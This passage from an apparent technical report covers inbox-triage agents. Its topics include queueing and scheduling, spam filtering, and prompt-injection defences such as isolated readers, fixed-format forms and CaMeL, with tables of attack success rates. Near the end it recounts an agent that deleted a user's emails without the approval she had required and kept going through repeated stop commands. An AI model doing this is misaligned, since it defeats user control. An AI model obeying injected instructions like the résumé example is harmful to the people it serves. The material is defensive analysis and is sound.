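The first part multiplies each instruction's value per session if the agent always followed it (*w*ᵢ) by the chance that the agent follows it (*q*ᵢ), then adds up the results. The second part multiplies the file's length in tokens, *C*(*S*), by a penalty per token, κ. The model assumes that adding an instruction never makes the agent more likely to follow the others. Its main result also assumes that the agent follows only a limited number of instructions on average, however many it is given.

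Under these assumptions, the best file has a maximum size that doesn't depend on how many good candidates there are. Suppose following an instruction adds 1 point and loading it subtracts 0.05 points. The agent follows a lone instruction 90% of the time, but follows at most three on average, however long the file is. Each instruction is worth 0.85 points on its own, so a curator who tests them one at a time would add them all. But the best file holds only four and is worth 2.8 points, while a file of 60 is worth 0 and a file of 100 is worth −2.

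Without dilution, the right policy would be to add everything that passes its own test. The result therefore depends on how quickly compliance falls as the file grows, and the evidence on that is mixed. The paper cites two studies of real configuration files that found no drop within the small ranges they tested. In its own experiments, the best file size stayed flat for two models as the candidate pool grew from 200 to 3,200.

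Pruning such a file by deleting the rules the agent ignores is also risky. How often an agent follows a rule doesn't show how useful the rule is, so a curator who deletes the most ignored rule may remove the most useful one, which could easily be "Ask before deleting".

### Delay cost and handling time

Once the agent has decided to handle several messages, the order matters. Suppose the user loses 60 points for every hour until message A is handled and 20 points for every hour until message B is handled. A takes 30 minutes to handle and B takes 5. The user loses fewer points in total if the agent handles B first, even though each hour of delay on A loses more points. B is then finished after 5 minutes, with a loss of 1.67 points, and A after 35 minutes, with a loss of 35, for a total of 36.67. If the agent handles A first, the user loses 30 points on A and 11.67 on B, which is finished after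 35 minutes, for a total of 41.67.

The difference arises because whichever message goes first delays the other. Doing A first makes B wait an extra half hour, at a cost of 10. Doing B first makes A wait an extra 5 minutes, at a cost of 5. In general, the agent should start with the message that has the highest ratio of delay cost to handling time. A scores 2 per minute and B scores 4, so B goes first. Queueing theorists call this the *c*μ rule, where *c* is the cost of delay and μ is the handling rate, or one divided by the average handling time. When a single server handles one item at a time, the rule minimises the expected total cost of waiting.

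An agent rarely knows in advance how long a message will take. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) found that this needn't matter much with one server. If the scheduler just uses the average handling time observed so far for each type of job, the total extra penalty for delay from not knowing the true averages stays below a fixed amount, however long it runs. This result assumes that the types are stable and that the scheduler can tell each job's type.

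Asking the agent to estimate how long a message will take to handle may not work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, had five frontier agents predict during a task how much more of their budget they would need. Task performance correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with prediction accuracy. The harness's timings of past messages are probably a safer source.

Deadlines cause a different problem. An email about a three o'clock meeting can wait until three without harm, but then the cost of delay jumps. A common extension of the *c*μ rule lets the cost of delay change over time but uses only its current rate. As *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) points out, the extended rule therefore prioritizes a message with a deadline only after the deadline has passed. In the paper's simulations of normal traffic, moving jobs with deadlines forward before they were due substantially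 reduced the total cost.

### The expected cost of delayed review

The *c*μ rule needs a delay cost for every message, and emails don't come with one. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out a way to estimate it. Their aim was to decide when a computer should interrupt its user about a new email. They sorted messages into classes, each of which loses value at its own rate, and trained a classifier to give the probability that a message belongs to each class. The expected cost of delayed review is then

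(time until review) × Σ (loss rate of class *i*) × (probability of class *i*).

Suppose a critical message loses 12 points of value for each hour it goes unread, and an ordinary one loses 1. A message with a 30% chance of being critical and a 70% chance of being ordinary has an expected loss of 4.3 points an hour. If the user will next check their email in half an hour, alerting them now saves an expected 2.15 points.

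The computer compares that saving with the expected harm of interrupting, which depends on what the user is doing. If an interruption does 5 points of harm while the user is writing and 1 while they are browsing, and there is a 60% chance that they are writing, the expected harm is 3.4 points. This exceeds the saving, so the computer should wait. Once the user is clearly browsing, the harm falls to 1 point and the alert is worthwhile. The prototype estimated the user's activity from their calendar, their typing and the sound in their office. The method also favours batching, because two such messages together save 4.3 points, so one alert about both may be justified when neither message would justify its own.

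An inbox agent that has to ask before deleting messages could use the same calculation to decide when to ask the user and how many questions to ask at once.

The classifier learned from about 1,500 emails. To test it, one of the researchers scored 200 of their own messages for urgency by hand, and the scores correlated strongly (0.9) with the system's estimates, though this result comes from only one person's mail. According to Microsoft's *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, the company had been using the system internally since 1998, and it was an ancestor of Outlook's focused inbox.

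### How long messages wait

Scheduling a fixed pile of messages is easier than handling a continuous stream. Cobham's *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), the original paper on priority queues, used the example of urgent messages going ahead of routine ones on a crowded communication channel.

Suppose an agent can handle 60 messages an hour, one minute each on average, and 54 arrive. The standard model makes three assumptions:

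- Messages arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times are exponential, which means many short ones and a few long ones.
- The agent finishes each message before starting the next.

The agent is then busy 90% of the time, a load of 0.9. If it takes messages in order of arrival, the average wait before it starts on one is

load / (1 − load) × average handling time = 0.9 / 0.1 × 1 minute = 9 minutes.

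Messages have to wait even though the agent has spare time, because random arrivals bunch together. The wait grows steeply near full capacity, from 1 minute at a load of 0.5 to 99 minutes at 0.99.

Now suppose that 6 of the 54 messages are urgent and go to the front of the queue. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the average wait for each class:

*R* / ((1 − load from higher classes) × (1 − load from higher classes and this one)).

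*R* is the average time left on the agent's current task when a message arrives, counting zero if the agent is idle. Here *R* is 0.9 minutes. Urgent messages make up a load of 0.1 and no other messages take priority over them, so they wait 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 minute. Ordinary messages wait 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.1) = 10 minutes. Priority adds very little to the wait for ordinary messages because there are so few urgent ones.

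If 42 of the 48 ordinary messages pass themselves off as urgent, the load of the urgent class rises to 0.8:

| | Wait in the urgent class | Wait for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 6 urgent messages | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 6 urgent messages and 42 false ones | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

The average wait over all 54 messages is 9 minutes in every row. *Queue with priorities*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, notes that assigning priorities leaves the total workload unchanged. In this example, one message can therefore move up only if others wait longer. The 42 senders who exaggerate cut their wait from 10 minutes to 4.5, while the six who don't exaggerate wait 45 minutes. Even senders who mean the agent no harm thus have a reason to exaggerate, which is one argument for charging senders for priority.

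#### Labels that drift upwards

The urgent class can also grow when nobody lies. Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, simulated an Indian outpatient department with 368 patients and six doctors. Fixed triage rules put 36 patients in the "high urgency" class, and they waited 1.1 minutes on average. An AI system that reassessed everyone every five minutes and checked medical histories put about 178 in the class, and they waited 52.2 minutes, longer than the 32 minutes high-urgency patients would have waited with no triage. The most critical patients still waited less under the AI system, 7.5 minutes compared with 36 without triage.

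The simulation can't show whether so many patients deserved a higher priority, because it makes their conditions worsen at random. But the effect on the queue is the same whether the labels are right or wrong.

Chatbots seem to lean the same way. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated the case as too urgent in 763 of their 786 errors. That bias is sensible for a single patient, but it overfills the urgent class when many cases compete. The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between categories. This suggests that a harness should ask a model to rank messages instead of labelling them, and let only the top few into the urgent class, so that the class stays small wherever the model would set its cutoffs.

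Even an accurate label can delay messages it doesn't cover. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used queueing theory to study software that moves suspicious brain scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Patients with the condition the software looked for waited much less, but those with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. An inbox agent that is good at spotting unpaid invoices would similarly delay a message from the user's doctor.

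### Filters and base rates

When urgent or relevant messages are rare, even a good filter passes mostly junk. Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages matter, and a filter passes 95% of those (its recall) and 2% of the rest (its false alarm rate). It lets through 19 messages that matter and about 200 that don't, so fewer than 9% of the messages that pass are worth reading.

The filter still saves a lot of time. At ten seconds a message, reading all 10,000 would take almost 28 hours, while reading the 219 that pass takes about 37 minutes. But the agent shouldn't assume that a message probably matters because it passed the filter. For half the passed messages to matter, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.2%, a tenth of its current rate.

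If the two filters' mistakes were independent, a second filter with the same error rates would leave about 18 messages that matter and only 4 that don't. It would drop one more message that mattered, in addition to the one the first had missed. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a message that resembles a real request closely enough to get past one filter is likely to get past another, especially if both run on the same model.

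The number of irrelevant messages matters as much as the filter's quality. If ten times as many arrived, the same filter would pass about 2,000 of them, along with the same 19 messages that matter.

### Receive livelock and load shedding

Filtering and ranking also use capacity, and in the extreme a system can spend all of it taking in work and finish none. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel*, studied this condition, called receive livelock, in computers that handle network traffic. Data arrives in small packets, and each arrival interrupts whatever the processor is doing. The operating systems of the time gave this intake absolute priority. Packets then went to a queue for further processing, and if the queue was full, the system discarded packets it had already spent time on.

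Livelock begins when the arrival rate exceeds one divided by the time it takes to accept one item. Suppose an inbox agent needs 10 seconds to open and classify a message and another 50 seconds to deal with it, and always classifies new mail first:

| Messages arriving per hour | Messages finished per hour |
|---|---|
| 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 48 |
| 240 | 24 |
| 360 | 0 |

At 360 messages an hour, classifying takes the full 3,600 seconds, so the agent has no time left to act on any of them. In Mogul and Ramakrishnan's measurements, a router running a program to screen out unwanted packets began to perform poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded almost none at about 6,000.

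They fixed this mostly by changing when the system dropped packets. It stopped accepting new ones when the screening program's queue was three quarters full and started again when the queue had drained to a quarter full. The network interface dropped excess packets before the processor did any work on them. Once the system had accepted a packet, it tried to finish processing it. Each source of packets also had a quota, so that no single stream could take over the processor. With these changes, throughput stayed steady under overload.

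A flood of packets could still leave other programs on the same machine with too little processor time. One test program made no measurable progress during a flood until the researchers also capped the share of processor time that packets could use. An inbox agent with other work to do needs a similar cap, or the mail will crowd out that work even if the agent handles every email efficiently.

Engineers use the term "load shedding" for deliberately refusing work like this. It is easier with an inbox than with a network, because an email the harness doesn't open stays in the mailbox, and the agent can return to it when fewer messages are arriving. Load shedding maintains the number of messages the agent finishes, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle any particular one. If 360 messages arrive in an hour and the harness picks 60 at random, an important message has a one in six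 chance of being picked.

### A sender who knows the rules

All these calculations assume that the mail varies but doesn't react to how the agent triages it. A hostile sender can choose when messages arrive, how long they take to handle and what to claim about them.

Timing alone can make messages wait much longer. If the 54 hourly messages all arrive on the hour instead of at random, their average wait rises from 9 minutes to 26.5, even though the agent's load is 90% in both cases. An email that arrives just after them waits about 54 minutes.

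Handling times are just as easy to manipulate. In the experiment with OTora, a single prepared input delayed an email agent by more than five minutes. Suppose one ordinary-looking message an hour adds five minutes of work to the usual 54. The load rises from 90% to just over 98%, and the average wait for ordinary mail rises from 10 minutes to about 74. The *c*μ rule would make this worse if the agent estimated handling times from the messages themselves, because a request that looked quick would go near the front of the queue. A harness could limit the damage by setting a message aside once it has used up its estimated time, but the model could then no longer assume that the agent finishes everything it starts.

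A filter's measured error rates also become unreliable when senders can adapt, because a 2% false alarm rate describes only past junk. If a sender finds a style of message that gets through half the time and sends 1,000 of them, 500 more reach the agent, and the share of passed messages that matter falls from about 9% to under 3%. With the payoffs in the earlier example and a price of 2, even the messages that pass the filter would no longer be worth reading.

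Labels matter most, because a priority queue works well against a flood only if the sender can't set them. If the flood consists of ordinary messages and the agent can reliably tell them from the six urgent ones, the urgent ones wait only about 1.1 minutes, however many ordinary messages arrive. The agent has at most one ordinary message to finish before it turns to them. If the sender instead adds 42 messages an hour that pass as urgent, the urgent class waits 5 minutes, and with 54 such messages an hour its queue grows without limit.

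The sender controls many of the cues in Horvitz and colleagues' classifier, such as a high-priority flag, a phrase like "as soon as possible", a future date or a question. In the example with two classes, wording that raised the estimated chance that a message is critical from 30% to 90% would raise its expected loss rate from 4.3 to 10.9 points an hour. Other cues depend on the recipient, such as whether the recipient has ever replied to the sender or works with them. These are harder to fake, though an attacker who takes over a colleague's account gets them all.

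An agent could base its urgent class only on cues of the second kind and cap how many places each sender can take. A flood of strangers would then be unlikely to crowd out people the user already knows, but it could still crowd out a stranger with a real emergency. The harness could reserve six places an hour for unknown senders and fill them at random, but if 600 of them wrote in that hour, the one with the emergency would have a 1% chance of a place.

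## Experiments on separating, ranking and refusing messages

Without opening an email, a harness can check whether the user has ever replied to its sender. But to find out which of 600 strangers has a real emergency, a model has to read at least part of each message. The sender controls that text, which may distract the model, start it on a pointless problem or give it an instruction that it obeys.

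Designers therefore try to limit what a model can do after it has read a message. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle and apply them to ten kinds of agent, including an email assistant and a résumé screener. They argue from how the designs work and report no experiments.

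### Reading each message in isolation

The design that suits an inbox best is one they call map-reduce, after a method for splitting large computations across many machines. With the 400 emails, it would work like this:

1. Before any model opens the mail, the main agent fixes the form of the answer. The form might ask for the kind of message, from a list of five, and its urgency from 0 to 10.
2. The harness starts a fresh copy of a model for each email. This reader gets one email and the blank form, but no tools and none of the user's private data.
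3. The reader fills in the form.
4. Ordinary software rejects any form with an entry that isn't allowed, and discards everything else the reader wrote.
5. The main agent, or a simple sorting program, works from the 400 forms and never sees the emails.

This form has 5 × 11 = 55 possible entries, or less than six bits of information. A hostile email can at most determine which of the 55 entries the main agent sees for that email. It can't change the user's rules or the form for any other email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files, where a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice.

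The design also leaves less text in the main agent's context window. If each form takes 20 tokens, the main agent receives 8,000 tokens instead of 600,000. With 300 tokens of instructions per reader, the readers process 720,000 tokens in total, which costs $5.76 at $8 per million. That cost grows in proportion to the number of emails, not with its square. The readers can also work in parallel. If each takes ten seconds and the harness runs 20 at once, all 400 emails take 200 seconds.

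Sometimes the agent needs text from an email, such as an address to write to. In a related design, the dual LLM pattern, the reader stores that text under a label. The main agent can tell a tool to use whatever is under the label, and ordinary software inserts the text when the tool runs, so the main agent never reads it.

Splitting the work also separates three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists these in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Of the three, the readers here have only exposure to untrusted content. But agents in use may have no such separation. The ones that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examined had no deliberate isolation policy, and their tools left results in one shared context.

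### Tests of fixed-format answers

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested isolated readers that could return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They also limited the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message. They built three agents, each in an ordinary and a protected version:

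- A shopping agent had to read customer reviews. The reader gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The main agent saw the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A calendar agent arranged meetings by email. The reader turned each email thread into a list of time slots from a fixed set.
- A bug-fixing agent worked from reports that anyone could submit. The reader returned the type of bug and the places in the code that looked suspicious, as file and line numbers.

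The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Attacks, ordinary | Attacks, protected | Tasks, ordinary | Tasks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 45.0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a score of 7 can't contain an instruction. They are therefore stronger evidence of security than a test with one hostile text per agent would normally provide. The figures for completed tasks are more informative. Isolation didn't reduce them when the relevant facts fitted the form, as meeting times do. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes, probably because it needed the bug report's explanation and the form had no room for it. Sorting an inbox is closer to the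 calendar task, while writing a thoughtful reply is closer to fixing a bug.

Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for developing the form and needed considerable testing before they settled on a design.

These defenses are not presented as a way to stop deception. A false invoice with no hidden instruction can still persuade a reader that it is urgent. Taking the median protects the shopping agent against a few false reviews but not against a flood of them. If nine customers have written honest reviews and someone adds ten false ones with the top score, the median is the top score.

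### Text fields and their leaks

In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the readers, called workers, can return short pieces of text such as names, but the main agent still has to declare the fields it wants before a worker sees the data. Workers can also call further tools. If a call could change anything, another model first checks it against the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text. If that model rejects the call, the system removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text and lets the worker try again, up to a limit.

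The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. All figures below are percentages for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7 | 63.5 |
| Isolated workers only | 2.2 | 56.1 |
| Isolated workers with checks and cleaning | 0.8 | 64.4 |
| Isolated workers, all text cleaned first | 0.2 | 50.9 |
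| CaMeL | 0.0 | 30.0 |

Isolation alone stopped most of the attacks. With the checks and cleaning but no isolation, 8.6% of attacks still succeeded. Wen and colleagues describe the full system as slightly more useful than an undefended agent, but the difference is less than one task in 97, so it is safer to conclude only that the defenses did not make the agent less useful. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The increase could be smaller for an inbox, where long emails would otherwise stay in the main agent's context window.

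Some attacks do get through the text fields. When attackers targeted these fields, their success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.4%, and to 2.1% when another model kept refining the attack. In banking, it reached 6.9%. A triage form doesn't need text fields, so an inbox agent can avoid this weakness while sorting messages.

Wen and colleagues also measured how the timing of hostile text affects attacks on an ordinary agent. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. Wen and colleagues attribute this decline to the text staying in the context, where the model processes it again at each step. That probably explains part of the pattern, but the agent also has fewer steps left in which to act on an instruction that arrives late.

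### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any use that breaks a security policy, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

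In the AgentDojo test, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. This result comes from a rerun by Wen and colleagues using GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may be especially bad at writing a complete program in advance. The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller with a stronger model.

Still, other systems that restrict the agent in advance have had similar losses. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first and then follows rules about where untrusted data may go. Adding the rules stopped the last four successful attacks, leaving none in 949 attempts, but lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The system rejected many plans because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. The same rule would stop an inbox agent from replying to an address it had found in an email.

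Another method lets the agent choose its tools before it reads anything and then disables the rest. In *The Same Zero* (2026), this stopped all 576 attacks on a DeepSeek banking agent, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. Without the defence, it completed 86.6% and fell for just 4.3% of the attacks. When Wen and colleagues tried the same defence with GPT-4o-mini on all of AgentDojo, it hardly reduced usefulness, but 8.3% of attacks succeeded. A designer can't assume either result will hold for a different model or job.

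Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected planning first to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because untrusted text should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. That is true of a request to send today's schedule to the boss, but not of a request to deal with the inbox, where the right action for each email depends on what it says. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to planning first for tasks like fixing software, in which an agent has to look at results and change course.

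Open-ended requests, such as "deal with my inbox", also seem to be more dangerous. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking tasks by how much the user had left for the agent to decide. With no defence, attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open and 13.9% of the time when the user had specified everything.

Hu and colleagues propose a compromise in which one agent reads everything but can't act, and sends a short hint to a second agent that acts but can't read the untrusted text. The first agent can see what the second already knows, so the hint only needs to supply what is missing for the next step. The harness limits the hint's length, and a detector screens the hint. They report that this preserved usefulness while preventing attacks on coding and office tasks. However, the protection depends on their observation that attacks on the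 strongest models need long texts, which could change. A short hint can also contain a lie, so a fixed form is safer for sorting mail.

### Sub-agents and recursive language models

Isolation helps even when nobody is attacking, because it keeps bulk text out of the main context window. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple formal version of this isolation. A model can pause and start a child context for part of the problem. When the child finishes, the system returns only its answer to the parent context and discards the rest.

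*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies this to very long inputs. The harness stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model little more than the input's length and opening text. The model then writes code to search the text, split it up and send pieces to other model calls. An agent with ordinary sub-agents can do something similar, but it has to write out each request, whereas a recursive language model can use a few lines of code to send each of the 400 emails to a separate call.

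The table shows GPT-5's scores, in percent, on two of their tests. The first is OOLONG, the test of classifying and counting. In the second, the model had to answer research questions by combining facts from a few documents out of 1,000.

| Method | Classify and count (131,000 tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the input directly | 44.0 | did not fit |
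| Compaction | 46.0 | 70.5 |
| Coding agent, input saved in a file | 52.0 | 94.0 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 36.0 | 88.0 |
| Recursive model with calls | 56.0 | 91.3 |

For the research questions, keeping the text outside the context window accounted for nearly all the improvement, and a coding agent that could search a file did just as well. Calls to other models mattered more for classifying and counting. These tasks are more like sorting an inbox because they require a judgement about every item. Code can find every email that contains the word "invoice", but it can't determine which invoices are real.

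The advantage over reading the input directly is six of the 50 classification tasks, and GPT-5 is well behind current models. Compaction was also at a disadvantage because its summaries came from the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which was used to save money. Salle and colleagues studied compaction in long agent tasks but left sub-agents for future work, so their results don't show which method is better for an agent at work.

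On the classifying tasks, recursive calls cost an average of $0.43, compared with $0.14 for direct reading. The standard deviation for recursive calls was $0.85, so some runs must have cost far more than the average. An inbox agent that worked this way would need a cap on the number of calls.

Recursion alone doesn't protect the agent from hostile text, because the main model can print part of an email into its own context and the other calls can return any text. An inbox agent would still need the fixed form.

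### Ranking and the choice among many offers

Once the forms are filled in, the agent has to rank the messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this problem for résumés. If one model reads them all together, a hostile résumé can include an instruction to ignore the other candidates, and the model may struggle with more than a few dozen résumés. Having a separate reader score each résumé and a program sort the scores means that a hostile résumé can raise only its own score.

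Isolation stops messages from discrediting one another, which is enough protection against one dishonest candidate but not against a flood. If the agent has time for ten messages and someone sends ten that each earn a perfect score, those ten can crowd out all the others without mentioning them.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by Microsoft researchers, shows what can happen when one agent does both the reading and the choosing. The researchers simulated a market in which agents bought meals or building work for customers from agents that represented businesses. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. Customers' welfare was the total value of their purchases minus the prices paid.

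Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare in the restaurant market by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. The researchers suspect that unsuitable businesses filled the agents' contexts and made a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

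The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses, but in the lowest case they report, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the agent chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. The order of search results mattered much less than the order in which offers arrived. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, the leading models chose each about equally often.

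It is less clear how much harm the preference for first offers did by itself. If the competing offers in that test were also identical, the customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. The preference harms customers when a better offer comes later, and a seller can exploit it simply by making an offer first. An inbox agent that acts on each email as it arrives has the same weakness. The harness can reduce it by holding the mail until a set time and then presenting the batch in random order.

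Bansal and colleagues also let businesses make false claims about themselves, such as invented awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but these tactics won more business from GPT-4o and two small open models. Senders can exaggerate the importance of their emails in the same way, so the weaker models would judge urgency poorly.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may choose better, but the effect is still worth testing for. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures booking agents' preferences, interprets a model's choices only if the model passes a check for the first-offer effect. If a model takes whatever comes first, its choices don't reveal its preferences. An inbox agent's owner can run a similar check by giving the agent the same emails in several orders and seeing whether the ranking changes.

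The marketplace experiment measured customers' gains, but the most important figure for triage is how many important messages the agent misses. The owner can estimate this by reading a random sample of the emails the agent set aside. The sample has to be fairly large. If the owner reads 50 out of 300 such emails and finds nothing important, the 300 could still include about 15 important ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.

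### Refusing messages

An agent can save more attention by refusing messages than by ranking them, but every rule for refusing shuts out some people it shouldn't.

*AutoDojo* tested one such rule, a filter called PIGuard that looks for text resembling an attack. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, and never with the filter. But the filter also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, presumably because it removed text that the agent needed. Attacks designed to get past the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it. These stronger attacks would probably have succeeded even more often against an undefended agent, so the filter may still have helped. Even so, a drop of 35 percentage points in completed tasks is a large loss for partial protection.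 In an inbox, such a filter would block honest emails that happened to read like instructions.

Four other rules rely less on a model's judgement:

| Rule | Who can get round it | Who it wrongly shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on messages per sender | Anyone with many addresses | A school or clinic that sends all its mail from one address, or a relative sending updates in an emergency |
| An allowlist of known senders | Anyone who takes over a listed account | Strangers, and friends with a new address |
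| Reading only the sender and subject | Anyone who writes a convincing subject line | People who write vague subject lines |
| Asking the user | Anyone who can send enough to tire the user out | Whoever comes up after the user has stopped paying attention |

A limit per sender works well against one careless or broken sender but does little against someone with 100 addresses, who can send 500 emails a day under a daily limit of five per address.

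An allowlist is the strictest of the four. The Frontier Model Forum gives it as one way to protect an email agent, but warns that such restrictions can make the agent less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered an allowlist of requests for a customer-service chatbot and found a similar drawback, since it would block any honest request unlike those the developers had thought of. Payment and vouching are other ways to let strangers in.

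An agent that reads only the sender and subject favours people who are good at writing subject lines, including practised senders of junk. The sender's address is more useful if the mail system has verified it, because ordinary software can then look it up without using a model.

Both sources warn against relying on the user's approval as a safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that people approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded, and that checking an email by voice is much harder than on a screen. The Forum's brief adds that if users click through requests without reading them, the approval step gives only an illusion of oversight.

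The four rules fail different people, so a harness can use one to correct another. It should also leave refused emails in the mailbox so the user can recover from a mistake.

### A procedure for the inbox

These pieces can be combined to triage the 400 emails. The numbers are only illustrative, and no experiment cited here tests the six steps together.

1. **Apply fixed rules before a model reads anything.** Ordinary software sets aside 40 exact copies. A limit of five emails per sender holds back another 60, which leaves 300. The software also cuts very long emails to a maximum length before passing them on. The wording of an email has no effect on any of this. The support for this step is mostly argument, although similar quotas were part of the changes that kept Mogul and Ramakrishnan's router working under overload.

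2. **Read each remaining email in isolation.** The harness gives 300 readers one email each and accepts only the fixed form. It also limits how much each reader can write, so that an email containing a pointless problem can't hold up the rest. Tests show that fixed forms stop injected instructions from reaching the main agent. Those tests covered reviews, meeting requests and bug reports, and they didn't measure how accurately a reader judges urgency.

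3. **Rank on signals that the sender can't set.** The harness puts 35 emails from people the user has replied to before at the top. The readers class 215 of the other 265 as newsletters, which leaves 50. The agent has time for ten of these, so the harness picks the five with the highest urgency scores and another five at random. A flood of false emergencies could take all of the first five places, but only its share of the random ones. This step follows from the queueing models, and the marketplace results support holding the mail and ranking it as a batch, but the particular split is untested.

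4. **Reserve part of the budget for the user.** The harness keeps, say, a fifth of the day's tokens and time for the user's own messages, which skip the queue and go straight to the main agent. It also keeps part of the context window free for them, much as Cohen proposed for browser agents. The case for this step rests on argument, not on tests with agents.

5. **Count what went unread.** At the end, software reports that the agent handled 45 emails and set aside 40 copies, 60 over the limit, 215 apparent newsletters and 40 that are still waiting. A sudden rise in any of these numbers could reveal a flood. The user can also read a random sample from each group to look for mistakes. The case for this step is a matter of statistics, and it depends on the user actually reading the sample.

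6. **Require approval for anything irreversible.** The agent asks one question about deleting the 215 newsletters, with a list of senders and subjects that software has copied from the mailbox. The delete tool then accepts only the identifiers the user approved. Replies to strangers also need approval, because a hostile email can influence the text of a reply even if the main agent never reads it. The unapproved deletions in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment are a good reason to put this check in the tool, but its protection in daily use depends on how carefully the user reads the list before approving it.

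## Agents under load in live use

People already give agents real inboxes and chat channels, mostly without these protections, and some of the failures are public. A report of one incident can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also usually weak evidence about the cause, because nobody reran the same session with one thing changed.

### The deleted inbox

The incident that prompted Wang and colleagues' laboratory test became public on 23 February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X about an agent running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) reproduces the posts. Yue had asked the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and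 killed every process there.

The screenshots show part of this. The agent ran commands to move emails to the trash, with comments about clearing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep, and looping until all the old mail was gone. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands.

The posts that Willison reproduces don't show how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) attributes a figure of more than 200 to Yue, while a speaker at the Mobile World Congress, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The size of the inbox is also uncertain, since Yue described it only as "too huge".

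The screenshots also don't show the cause. Yue's explanation was that the inbox triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. This is plausible. The same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, and Wang and colleagues later produced the same failure in the laboratory. But the real inbox differed from the test one in more than size, and there are other explanations:

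- According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue gave it this one. It may have carried on with the job it had. Her word "too" would have made that easier.
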